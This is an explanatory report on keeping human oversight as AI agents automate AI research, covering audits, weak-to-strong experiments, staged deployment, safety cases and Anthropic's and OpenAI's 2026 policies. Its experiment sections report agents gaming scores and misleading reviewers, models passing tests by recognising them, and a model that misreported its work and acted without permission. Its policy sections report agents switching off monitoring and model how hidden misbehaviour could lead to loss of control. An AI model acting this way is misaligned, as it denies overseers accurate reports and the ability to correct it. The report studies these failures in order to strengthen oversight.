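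The grades are a more direct measure of people's understanding than how much code they review or how often they intervene. The audits might also improve that understanding. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked an automated system's work more carefully.

Auditing a sample of projects would work best for catching widespread problems. If staff didn't understand 20 percent of their projects, 20 random audits would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one of them. If they didn't understand 2 percent, the chance would be only 33 percent. Auditors could improve the odds by choosing the projects with the greatest influence on future models, such as new scoring rules.

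The audits are still a proposal, and Bodkin and colleagues know of no published safety regime for frontier AI that makes continued development depend on such evidence. The auditors would need enough expertise to recognise a fluent but shallow answer. Staff could prepare by having an AI system explain the work to them, which might give them a real understanding or just enough to get through the meeting. A team could also explain its design perfectly without knowing that an agent had hidden something in the code, so a company would need to test for planted flaws as well.

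## Whether AI systems can help people oversee AI

At Anthropic, AI monitors already read far more of agents' work than people do. Many researchers also want AI systems to do oversight research, such as finding and fixing faults in new models and designing better tests. In Chan and colleagues' terms, automation raises the demand for oversight. If AI raises the capacity for oversight at least as fast, and companies use that capacity, the oversight gap between the two need not widen. People could then delegate much of AI development without losing control of it.

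### Checking work and doing it

Whether AI systems can help people oversee AI depends on whether people can check the systems' work more easily than they could do it themselves. If a researcher needs 40 hours to develop a training method but only two to check one developed by an agent, the researcher can vouch for 20 methods in the time it would take to develop one. If checking also took 40 hours, the researcher could vouch for no more methods than they could develop alone. A quick check that missed half the flaws would be little better, because the company would adopt 20 methods without knowing which were still flawed.

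The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), describes two feedback loops. Better AI speeds up work on AI capabilities, and safe access to better AI speeds up work on handling those capabilities safely. He most fears a future where the capabilities loop runs at full speed while safety work is still limited by slow, scarce human labor. He therefore wants developers to aim for AI that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts. He thinks this is much easier than aligning a superintelligence directly, and would help with that task. People could evaluate such a system's research as it appeared and step in when they found a problem, which would let them keep supervising it without slowing it down.

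Carlsmith distinguishes between judging a piece of research and judging the process that produced it. AI can help with both. One proposed method, called debate, has two AI systems argue about a result until the dispute comes down to a claim that a person can judge. To judge the process, people can study how an AI system behaves on tasks they can grade, then use the results to predict its behavior on tasks they can't. Carlsmith isn't sure how much such help can achieve. He doubts, for instance, that it would let average online gig workers evaluate new research in string theory.

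### A weak model teaching a strong one

Anthropic has tested automated research on a problem that resembles oversight itself, which is how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for a future AI that surpasses them. Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had a small model judge which of two chatbot replies was better, and a model about eight times its size learned from those judgements, including the wrong ones. They scored each training method by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

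(student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score).

The best possible score is the score the strong model gets when it learns from correct answers. If the teacher were right 60 percent of the time and the best possible score were 80 percent, a student that reached 70 percent would have recovered half the gap between them.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work and recovered 23 percent of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97 percent of it in five days, working a total of 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

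People had chosen the problem, the data and the scoring rule, and had given each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that without these starting points, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and recovered much less, though still almost three times as much as the researchers. The agents could also submit answers for scoring without limit, so part of their lead may come from keeping answers that happened to score well.

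Some agents cheated. On maths problems, one found that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. On coding problems, where the models had to predict whether a program was correct, agents ran the program instead. Agents also discovered correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether their score rose. The researchers had not foreseen any of these tricks, but they caught them and disqualified the entries.

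The agents' best method also worked on new data, where it recovered 94 percent of the gap in maths and 47 percent in coding. Their second-best method recovered 75 percent in maths but made coding worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' stronger ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect this was because they used a simple method to elicit the model's judgements. They also warn that agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with.

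Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have needed to propose them. This supports the assumption that checking is easier, although they did not measure the difference. They expect checking to become harder if developers reward agents only for results.

### Fixing ten known failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) gave agents the more practical job of training ten kinds of misbehaviour out of existing models.

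| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Abandons the truth to agree with the user |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request hidden in a manipulative prompt |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction planted in the data it is processing |
| Power seeking | Acquires resources covertly or does harm for an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure |
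| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods and tried them on a small model. Each attempt had about half an hour on one chip. A method's score was the geometric mean of its improvements on three to five public tests. A method that fixes 80 percent of the problem on one of two tests and none of it on the other scores zero, rather than the 40 percent an ordinary average would give, so an agent can't win by doing well on only one test. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that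 made the model significantly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

The agents' leading methods reduced all ten failures, including on an extra test the agents never saw. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. They also nearly always appeared in longer conversations in which an automated auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of about six hours of searching.

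Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts per failure, while people submitted about four ideas per failure. If all the methods were equally good and scores differed only by chance, the best of 150 would still score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of four about one. Chance can't easily explain the improvement on the extra test, but that test compared the trained models with untrained ones rather than with the human ideas.

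Giving agents a human idea to start from did not help either. Chen and colleagues ran 30 searches that began with a researcher's idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. In the April study, by contrast, assigned starting points helped a lot. The agents in the August study used a newer model and began by reading a shared survey of the literature, which may have given them enough direction.

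In the experiment most relevant to building successors, an AI system trained a slightly more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some initial training but not most of Anthropic's alignment training. The resulting model scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the model that Anthropic released. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples. However, Sonnet 5 had been optimising the score on that same audit, and Anthropic's full training has to address far more than ten failures.

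Chen and colleagues also tried to keep the work easy to check. Before each attempt, an agent had to write a short paper explaining its method and could not revise the paper after seeing the results. AI monitors compared the paper with the code and rejected methods that broke the rules. A later review found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but eight had tried to mislead the reviewer. The true rate could be higher, because Claude Opus 4.8 was both the researcher and the judge of suspected cheating. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

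### Research that nobody can score

Both experiments gave agents a number to improve. Carlsmith thinks this kind of research is the easiest for AI to automate, and that work on AI capabilities includes a lot of it. He is also fairly optimistic about automating ordinary empirical science, where people can check whether a hypothesis fits the data and predicts something new. Much alignment research is like this, but some of it is closer to philosophy or forecasting, where neither an experiment nor a proof can settle the question and people have to rely on thinking about it. People have a much weaker record of reaching agreement in such fields.

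Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that every safety assessment depends on judgements of this kind. They imagine a company that uses each generation of agents to study whether the next is safe. The company can't test a new model by giving it the chance to cause a catastrophe, so agents have to run substitute tests, and someone has to decide what the results imply about a more capable system. If human judgement on that question is systematically wrong, agents that learn from it will be wrong in the same way. The company could then deploy a misaligned model with great confidence, even if no agent had tried to deceive anyone.

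People make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect those made by AI systems doing research to be harder to find. An agent might make a mistake that no person would think to look for, such as giving an honesty test a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Training on human approval also removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.

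Suppose AI agents write 100 research papers, of which 16 contain an obvious error and four others contain a subtle one. If reviewers catch 90 percent of the obvious errors and 20 percent of the subtle ones, about five flawed papers get through. If training removes all the obvious errors, about three still get through, even though the agents' work now looks much more reliable. If the agents then write ten times as many papers, about 32 flawed ones get through.

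Another problem is that many pieces of evidence may share a weakness. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its new model is pursuing a hidden goal. AI agents then write ten papers, each reporting evidence that is twice as likely if the model has no hidden goal as if it has one. If the papers are independent, the chance of a hidden goal falls to about 1 in 4,000. But suppose all ten depend on the same assumption, which has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, the results would look just as good for a model with a hidden goal. The chance then falls only to about 1 in 40, and any number of further papers based on the same assumption would hardly reduce it.

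Agents are especially likely to share assumptions because copies of one model have the same training and biases. Bowkis and colleagues think existing methods of AI-assisted checking, including debate, don't handle this well. These methods break a hard question into easier parts, but someone still has to judge some of those parts and work out how the answers depend on one another.

Anthropic acknowledges that most alignment problems are not as neat as the one in its April study. It hopes that better ways for weak models to teach strong ones could eventually be used to train agents to evaluate less clearly defined work. Bowkis and colleagues would ask how anyone could tell whether this had worked, since people can't directly measure performance on a task they can't judge. They suggest practising on problems where the answer is known but hidden from the supervisor. For instance, non-experts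 could use AI to judge work in a specialist field, and experts could then check their judgements.

Carlsmith is more hopeful than Bowkis and colleagues because he thinks automated empirical research could improve the methods for judging everything else. AI agents could run thousands of experiments on debate, detecting deception, and how training carries over to new situations. Both agree that the judgement problem is unsolved. They differ mainly on how much experiments can do to solve it before someone has to rely on the answer.

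### When a model passes the tests

Experiments are of little use if a model behaves well only because it is being tested. Anthropic's *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (August 2026) found that standard tests did not distinguish a model trained to be misaligned from production models.

A reward seeker is a model that tries to work out what its grader will reward and then does that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) explains that such a model may do very well on alignment tests but behave badly when nobody is grading it, or when the grader is easy to fool. OpenAI notes that a model might seek a good grade for its own sake or to protect another goal, for example by avoiding modification.

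The more often a misaligned model would pass an alignment test, the less a pass should reassure a company. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of being misaligned, and an aligned model would pass 90 percent of the time. If a misaligned model would pass only 10 percent of the time, a pass reduces the chance of misalignment to about 0.6 percent. If a misaligned model would pass as often as an aligned one, the chance stays at 5 percent.

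The August result shows that misaligned models can pass standard tests, but it doesn't show that ordinary training often produces such models. It still matters for automated alignment research, because an agent that keeps whichever training method scores best may choose one that teaches a model to please graders. Hiding some tests from the agent, as Chen and colleagues did, prevents it from tailoring a method to them. But a model that had learned to please graders could still pass a hidden test if it recognised that it was being graded.

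In *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* (2025), Joshua Clymer considers when developers could let AI take over from them. He wants safety researchers to concentrate on safely replacing themselves with AI agents rather than on controlling vastly superhuman systems. But agents might behave well for months on research that people can check, then betray them once given the job of building a successor. In the discussion of his proposal, one suggestion is that developers might be able to detect such a plan. Another is to use a group of agents that fail in different ways and can notice one another's faults.

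Using varied agents would make shared errors less likely, provided their training really differed. Monitors could detect a hidden plan only as long as they could still follow an agent's reasoning.

Carlsmith adds that developers might get useful research even from agents that are scheming against them, a prospect he finds "quite scary". Developers would need a strong ability to judge the research itself, because such agents could sabotage it or hold back their best ideas.

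### A model of the race

As AI systems become more capable, they can help people find misbehaviour, but they can also get better at hiding it. *Dynamical models of AI governability*, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, tries to calculate which effect is stronger. It divides the AI work that goes into building new AI into two pools. Cooperative work makes future systems easier to oversee and correct, and uncooperative work makes them harder to. Each kind of work tends to produce more of itself, but cooperative work also produces some uncooperative work by accident, which the paper calls leakage.

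A simplified version shows the main idea. Let *q* be the uncooperative share of the work, *k* the rate of leakage, and *o* the share of uncooperative work that developers find and fix. Suppose that both pools reproduce equally well, that AI does all the work, and that fixing turns uncooperative work into cooperative work. In the long run,

*q* = *k*(1 − *o*) / (*k*(1 − *o*) + *o*).

| Share found and fixed | Uncooperative share with 5% leakage | Uncooperative share with 2.5% leakage |
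|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 2% |
| 30% | 10% | 6% |
| 15% | 22% | 12% |
| 5% | 49% | 32% |

This version holds *o* constant, but in EleutherAI's full model, cooperative AI and people develop better monitoring while uncooperative AI develops ways to evade it. Monitoring also has to keep up with AI systems that become more complex as automation grows. If uncooperative work increases, developers catch a smaller share of it, so more of it carries over into the next generation. Pistillo and colleagues describe a similar misalignment cycle, but in EleutherAI's model the chance of repair depends on how much trustworthy AI help is left.

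With EleutherAI's central estimates, the uncooperative share settles at about 25 percent. EleutherAI treats anything above 10 percent as high-risk, though it admits that the line is somewhat arbitrary. Any one of these changes would bring the share below 10 percent:

- Leakage is about half the central estimate.
- Uncooperative work is about 30 percent less effective at reproducing itself than cooperative work.
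- Developers invest about three times as much in monitoring.
- Developers fix known problems about six times as fast.

In the model, even extremely fast repairs leave the uncooperative share at about 8 percent, because developers can fix only what they have found. Better human work at the start doesn't change the long-run result, because AI eventually does nearly all the work. Lasting control in the model therefore depends on the quality of AI help and on continued investment in monitoring, rather than on getting a single handoff right.

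The 25 percent figure is not a reliable forecast. According to a companion post, *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control*, the model predicts a full takeover if uncooperative work becomes only about 3 to 4 percent better at reproducing itself. Nobody has measured this quantity well. EleutherAI also treats all AI misbehaviour as if it could spread to successors, which it says is not true today. If only a tenth of misbehaviour could spread, the uncooperative share would end up at about 1.5 percent. The model also assumes that developers never respond to bad news by spending more on safety.

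The model is more useful for judging what to measure. When EleutherAI ran it with many combinations of plausible values, 35 percent of the runs ended well. Among runs where developers observed no more misbehaviour than today by the time AI contributed as much to AI development as people did, 60 percent ended well, compared with 29 percent of runs where they observed more. But for every run that ended well, another ended badly with almost the same observed misbehaviour, so a clean record could not show that a company was safe.

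Developers could check how thorough their earlier tests were by running new tests on old models. If each new test finds more misbehaviour in the same model, the earlier tests missed some. EleutherAI found this pattern in the reports Anthropic publishes with its models. If new tests stop finding more, developers may have found most of the misbehaviour, unless the tests have stopped improving. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* therefore recommends that companies keep their old models, the tests they used, and records of how the models worked during development.

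## Staged deployment and decisions reserved for people

A company that can't prove a new model is safe can still limit the damage the model could do while people learn more about it. In staged deployment, the company gives the model more users and permissions in steps, and each step depends on evidence from the one before. A fault that appears early then has limited effects, and the company can take the permissions back.

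### From a few staff to the public

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, divides a model's life into three stages. OpenAI first trains and tests the model in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments). Employees then use it for practical work, and finally outsiders get access. The model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

The table below starts with the first use by staff. It splits both internal and external deployment into a small trial and unrestricted use, because the trial carries much less risk. The table combines elements of company practice with published proposals, and no company has published exactly this procedure.

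| Stage | New permissions | Evidence needed first | Who decides | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited internal use | A few dozen staff use the system on copies of code and data, with no internet access. | Tests for dangerous abilities and hidden goals; failed attempts to break out of the sandbox | A deployment team that did not build the model | An escape attempt, or a serious action that the monitors missed |
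| Wider internal use | The system changes shared code, runs experiments within a computing limit and helps prepare training data. | Weeks of monitored work; a known detection rate for planted flaws | An internal oversight board | Unauthorised changes, or more warnings than people can review |
| Selected outside users | Vetted organisations use it on their own systems. | Tests of safeguards against misuse; a full record of internal incidents | Company leaders, advised by a safety group | Harm to a third party, or misuse that the safeguards did not stop |
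| General release | Anyone can use it within the company's rules. | A good record with varied outside users; enough staff to handle incidents | Company leaders, overseen by the board | A serious fault that the company can't fix by restricting one feature |

Suppose a model that does AI research proposes a new scoring rule for training. During limited internal use, an engineer who agrees has to copy the rule into the real code by hand, but during wider internal use the model can make the change itself. It can then affect its successor, so the move to wider internal use needs the strictest check against a loss of control. The number of outside users matters more for other dangers, such as criminals using the model to write malware.

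Returning a system to an earlier stage of deployment does not undo the work it has already done. If a model that prepared training data turns out to be misaligned, the company also has to find the data the model produced and the answers it scored. In September 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers keep track of all such uses so they can remove the effects, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Without these records, a company could withdraw the model and still train the next one on its output.

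### Why a check at public release comes too late

Most legal duties begin at the third or fourth stage. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that current rules require very little disclosure about internal development and use, and that obligations mainly apply once a company releases a system. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues noted that the US and British government institutes tested models only before external deployment and could not track those used inside companies.

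*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argues that the most advanced systems will always exist first inside the companies that build them. AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable labour these companies have, so automating their work is one of the best uses for a new model. A model could therefore spend months writing code, data and tests for its successor before anyone reviews it for release. Anthropic had its Mythos-class models for about four months before their general release. A check at general release could have kept a flawed model away from most customers, but it would have come too late to keep the model out of Anthropic's own research.

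Some models may never go through a release check. Stix and colleagues expect companies to have growing reasons to keep their best systems internal, possibly for as long as they use them. These internal systems may also have fewer safeguards and more permissions than public ones, and customers and independent researchers would have no chance to find their faults.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* therefore recommends testing for hidden goals before internal use and limiting which staff can use the system and for what. A technical team would monitor internal use, and a separate board would supervise the decisions. The company would also write a system card before internal deployment and share it with cleared staff and the relevant government agencies. Existing law might already allow some of this. The report reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European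 Union and found that "deploy" could usually be read to include internal use.

A check before internal use has a drawback that a check before release doesn't. Researchers learn about a model by working with it, so they would struggle to gather evidence that it is safe if they had to prove this before anyone could use it. This is the main reason to start with a small group and few permissions.

### What testing can show

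Suppose a company runs 3,000 tests of a new model and sees no serious failure. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no serious failure is (1 − *p*)^3000. That chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.001, so the company can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

Anthropic's volume is at least 50 million transcripts a week, so a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean at least 50,000 failures a week. The tests can't rule out that many, though the true number could be far lower or even zero.

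| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures a week at 50 million transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 500 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 5 |
| 150 million | 1 in 50 million | 1 |

Running the same 30 scenarios 100 times each would give much weaker evidence than running 3,000 different tests, because repetition would not reveal a fault that none of the 30 scenarios triggers.

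The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same in tests as in use, but there is evidence against this. *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, an informal review that miclchen wrote with Claude's help, describes a finding that GLM-5, a model with public weights, misbehaved much less often when its output mentioned that it might be in a test. In separate tests by Apollo Research, Claude Sonnet 4.5's output included similar remarks in 58 percent of scenarios.

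If a model recognised 58 percent of the 3,000 tests and always behaved well in those, only 1,260 would be informative. The company could then rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 420, or nearly 120,000 failures a week. If the model recognised every test, a perfect score would provide no evidence about its behaviour in use.

A trial with real work reduces this problem. Suppose staff give the model 20,000 tasks a week for three weeks and notice no serious failure. If they would notice every failure, they could rule out failure rates above 1 in 20,000. If they would notice only a third, they could rule out only rates above about 1 in 6,700. That limit is much better than the one from 3,000 tests, but it still allows up to 7,500 failures a week in full use.

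However, a small trial will probably miss very rare faults. A fault that occurs once in 10 million tasks has a 0.6 percent chance of appearing in a trial of 60,000 tasks, but would occur about five times a week at 50 million tasks a week. People would probably first encounter it during wider use, so the company has to be able to stop the system at that stage too. The trial also provides little evidence of what a model would do with permissions it doesn't have yet. A model that would corrupt training data if it had access may look reliable in a trial that doesn't give it access.

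### Safety cases

A company can't determine from tests alone whether a model is safe enough, so it also has to consider other reasons, such as limits on what the model can access. A safety case combines these reasons and their supporting evidence into one argument that the model is safe enough for a given context of use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the practice to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, including inside the company.

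Each stage of deployment needs its own safety case, because a good argument for letting 30 people use a model in a sandbox does not justify letting the model edit training data.

The review by miclchen distinguishes three kinds of safety argument, which developers usually combine. A developer can argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop the model if it tried, or that the model has no goals that would lead it to try. The first argument is the simplest, but it stops working as models improve. METR relied mainly on it for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which could complete tasks of about 2 hours 40 minutes half the time. By February 2026, the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours.

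Using three arguments is safer than relying on one, provided they don't all fail for the same reason. A model that deliberately held back in tests would seem less capable, easier to stop and better aligned than it was. A safety case should therefore show whether its conclusion would still hold if the model had recognised the tests.

On 29 September, OpenAI proposed that developers write a safety case before training a frontier model with reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the case would cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Developers would track how often a model recognises tests and set limits that block further progress. They would store agents' transcripts so that nobody could alter them.

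Several senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. According to IT之家, the leaders in charge of the run would be accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews.

Giving each leader a veto helps most when the leaders judge independently. If three leaders would each recognise a dangerous run half the time, independent judgment would lead at least one to veto it in 87.5 percent of cases. If all three relied on the same misleading summary, the figure could be close to 50 percent. Separate vetoes also block more safe runs. If each leader independently rejected 10 percent of safe runs by mistake, the company would lose 27 percent of them, and staff would probably press the leaders to object less often.

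OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Its September guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment. They could prevent a dangerous training run, but they include no rule for when a finished model may start working on its successor.

### OpenAI's decisions in 2026

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous capability that require safeguards. At the "High" level, the company must sufficiently reduce the risk before it deploys a model. At the "Critical" level, it must do so during development, whether or not it plans a release. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions.

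OpenAI had to apply the stricter rule in August, when it found that GPT-6 Astra might have Critical cybersecurity abilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra on 7 August until that work met tighter security requirements. OpenAI had already restricted what its frontier models could do in research clusters after the Hugging Face attack. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company then restored a more limited way for models to run code and assessed each job before letting it resume. OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority in the move to the more secure systems.

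This shows that a company can send a model back to a more restricted stage before release. OpenAI reported that doing so took substantial engineering work and caused delays, and the additional monitoring added an estimated 20 percent to the computing power the monitored models used. But the restrictions came after the Hugging Face attack, so they are weaker evidence that the company would have restricted its models based on test results alone.

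OpenAI began releasing Astra to a limited set of organisations in early September, before opening it more widely to paying users. It planned to give only a small group of testers access to the model's full cybersecurity abilities. A company can stage access to particular abilities as well as to the whole model.

Later that month OpenAI cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at OpenAI. She said the new model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done. It also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

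The cancellation is good evidence that internal tests can stop a release. It is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that was dangerous but commercially attractive. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further and use it for future GPT-6 models. That is reasonable if the faults came from the training that followed the base model, but the company would have to show that further training had removed them rather than taught the model to hide them.

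By November OpenAI had added some rules for the earlier stages. It says frontier training should take place without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the training systems. OpenAI relies more on containment during training, when a model's alignment is least certain, and more on alignment as the model gains access to real systems. The weak point is the move from training to real systems, because the evidence of good behaviour comes largely from an environment where the model could do little harm. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group "may" review decisions to move a model to the next stage, which leaves it unclear when a review is compulsory.

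Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed checks based on capability rather than deployment. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models were about to exceed an agreed limit. For the first limit, they would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the model. The checks would apply even to a model that never left the company. OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, but Pachocki concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without appearing to approach the limit.

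### What Anthropic's policy requires

Anthropic relies more on written risk assessments than on a fixed series of stages. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, requires regular risk reports that cover all its public models and any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models. Such internal models include, at a minimum, those that Anthropic deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

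If the company finds between reports that it has such an internal model, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Unlike a check at release, this requirement covers internal use, but the analysis can come after the company has started using the model.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk report is adequate and whether development or deployment should go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors. A report needs explicit approval from the board and the trust only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' AI systems already pose.

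Until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, regardless of what its competitors did. Version 3.0 of the policy removed that commitment. The old commitment had allowed some flexibility, because an earlier version of the policy permitted temporary measures when the company couldn't put the required safeguards in place immediately. But those measures still had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

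Anthropic says it made the change because of competition. It argued that if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. The company also stopped listing the exact controls that future models would need, because it found such lists too rigid. It now recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems are safe.

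Under the policy, Anthropic still promises delays in some circumstances once it has a model that crosses its threshold for automated research, or in some cases when it is about to have one.

| Competitors' position | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have a comparable model | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
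| Strong evidence that all those with comparable models can make strong safety arguments | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good overall |
| Some are close behind and have weak safeguards | No specific commitment to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

The last situation is the most dangerous, and a close race makes it more likely. Anthropic is right that stopping alone might achieve little, but every company in such a race could say the same, and then none would stop. The new policy therefore does more to reveal risk than to limit it. It requires Anthropic to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous.

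### Which decisions to reserve

At both companies, people still make the most consequential decisions. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to list the decisions they will never delegate to AI agents, however capable the agents become. Their examples include approving large training runs, deploying a model internally, weakening the oversight of agents, and shutting down agents or training runs.

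A rule about large training runs has to count related runs together. If agents need approval only for runs that use more than 1 percent of a company's computing power, 20 agents could each start a run just below the limit and together use nearly 20 percent of the company's computing power without approval. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report how much computing power agents can use at their own discretion, including groups of agents that can coordinate.

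Internal deployment belongs on the list because an agent that could approve it might give its own successor access to the company's research. So does weakening the monitoring, because that would make every other rule harder to enforce. Agents at OpenAI have already launched deployments with monitoring switched off, so in addition to writing the rule, the company has to withhold the passwords and permissions an agent would need to turn monitoring off.

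Shutdown is different because delay can be dangerous. If only a person could stop an agent, it would keep running while staff tried to reach that person. A company could let automated monitors stop an agent at any time but allow only people to restart it. OpenAI's September guidelines come close to this, since a training run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority warning in time. A faulty monitor could repeatedly interrupt useful safety work, so people would need to review the stops too.

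The companies have made few firm commitments about which decisions to reserve for people. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic is considering "human review and approval of certain decisions" but has not said which ones. Anthropic's policy names the people who approve risk reports, which in practice reserves part of the decision for people. OpenAI says nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. That position could still allow agents to take over almost every decision, as long as people kept a small part in the process.

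### When a signature is not a decision

A person can sign off on every important decision and still have little influence over any of them. Pistillo and colleagues cite a 1997 paper by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole that distinguishes formal from real authority in organisations. Someone with formal authority has the right to decide, but often approves whatever better-informed subordinates propose, which gives the subordinates real authority. AI agents could gain real authority in the same way, as the trial with secretly biased agents suggests.

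Suppose an agent recommends a new training run and writes the summary, the risk assessment and the list of alternatives. A manager who reads only these documents can refuse, but has no good basis for doing so. To make a real decision, the manager needs some information the agent did not select, such as an engineer's own test or an objection from another team. Clymer and colleagues argue that developers should not rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems.

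Anthropic's policy gives its leaders some independent sources of criticism. At least 200 employees must receive the complete risk report, and staff can report violations anonymously. The policy also bars agreements that would stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. In July, though, Anthropic dropped its promise to share the complete report with all staff who have regular clearance. It narrowed access to protect sensitive information as the company grew, but fewer people can now spot errors in the report.

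The manager also needs a realistic option to refuse. If a company has promised customers a new model and reserved three months of computing power to train it, refusing on the last day would be very expensive. It would be easier to refuse after a small trial run, before the company had committed most of the money. Reviewers could agree in advance which results would stop the project, so that they don't have to invent a standard under pressure.

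Finally, people need enough time to understand each decision. A committee that has ten hours a week and needs four hours per decision can properly consider two or three a week. If agents send it 30 proposals a week, it has 20 minutes for each. A company that reserves too many decisions for people may therefore end up with less human judgement than one that reserves only a few.

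## Outside inspection and slowing development

At Anthropic and OpenAI, the company's own employees decide whether a new model is safe enough to use. They may be careful and honest, but they know that a long delay costs the company money and could let a competitor get ahead. If the company keeps a model for its own research, nobody outside can look for faults that staff missed.

Outside testing just before a release provides only partial oversight. When the UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around a model's refusals across many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the weakness. But according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute could not properly test the final version, and OpenAI had no obligation to wait for the institute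 before releasing it.

### Embedded evaluators

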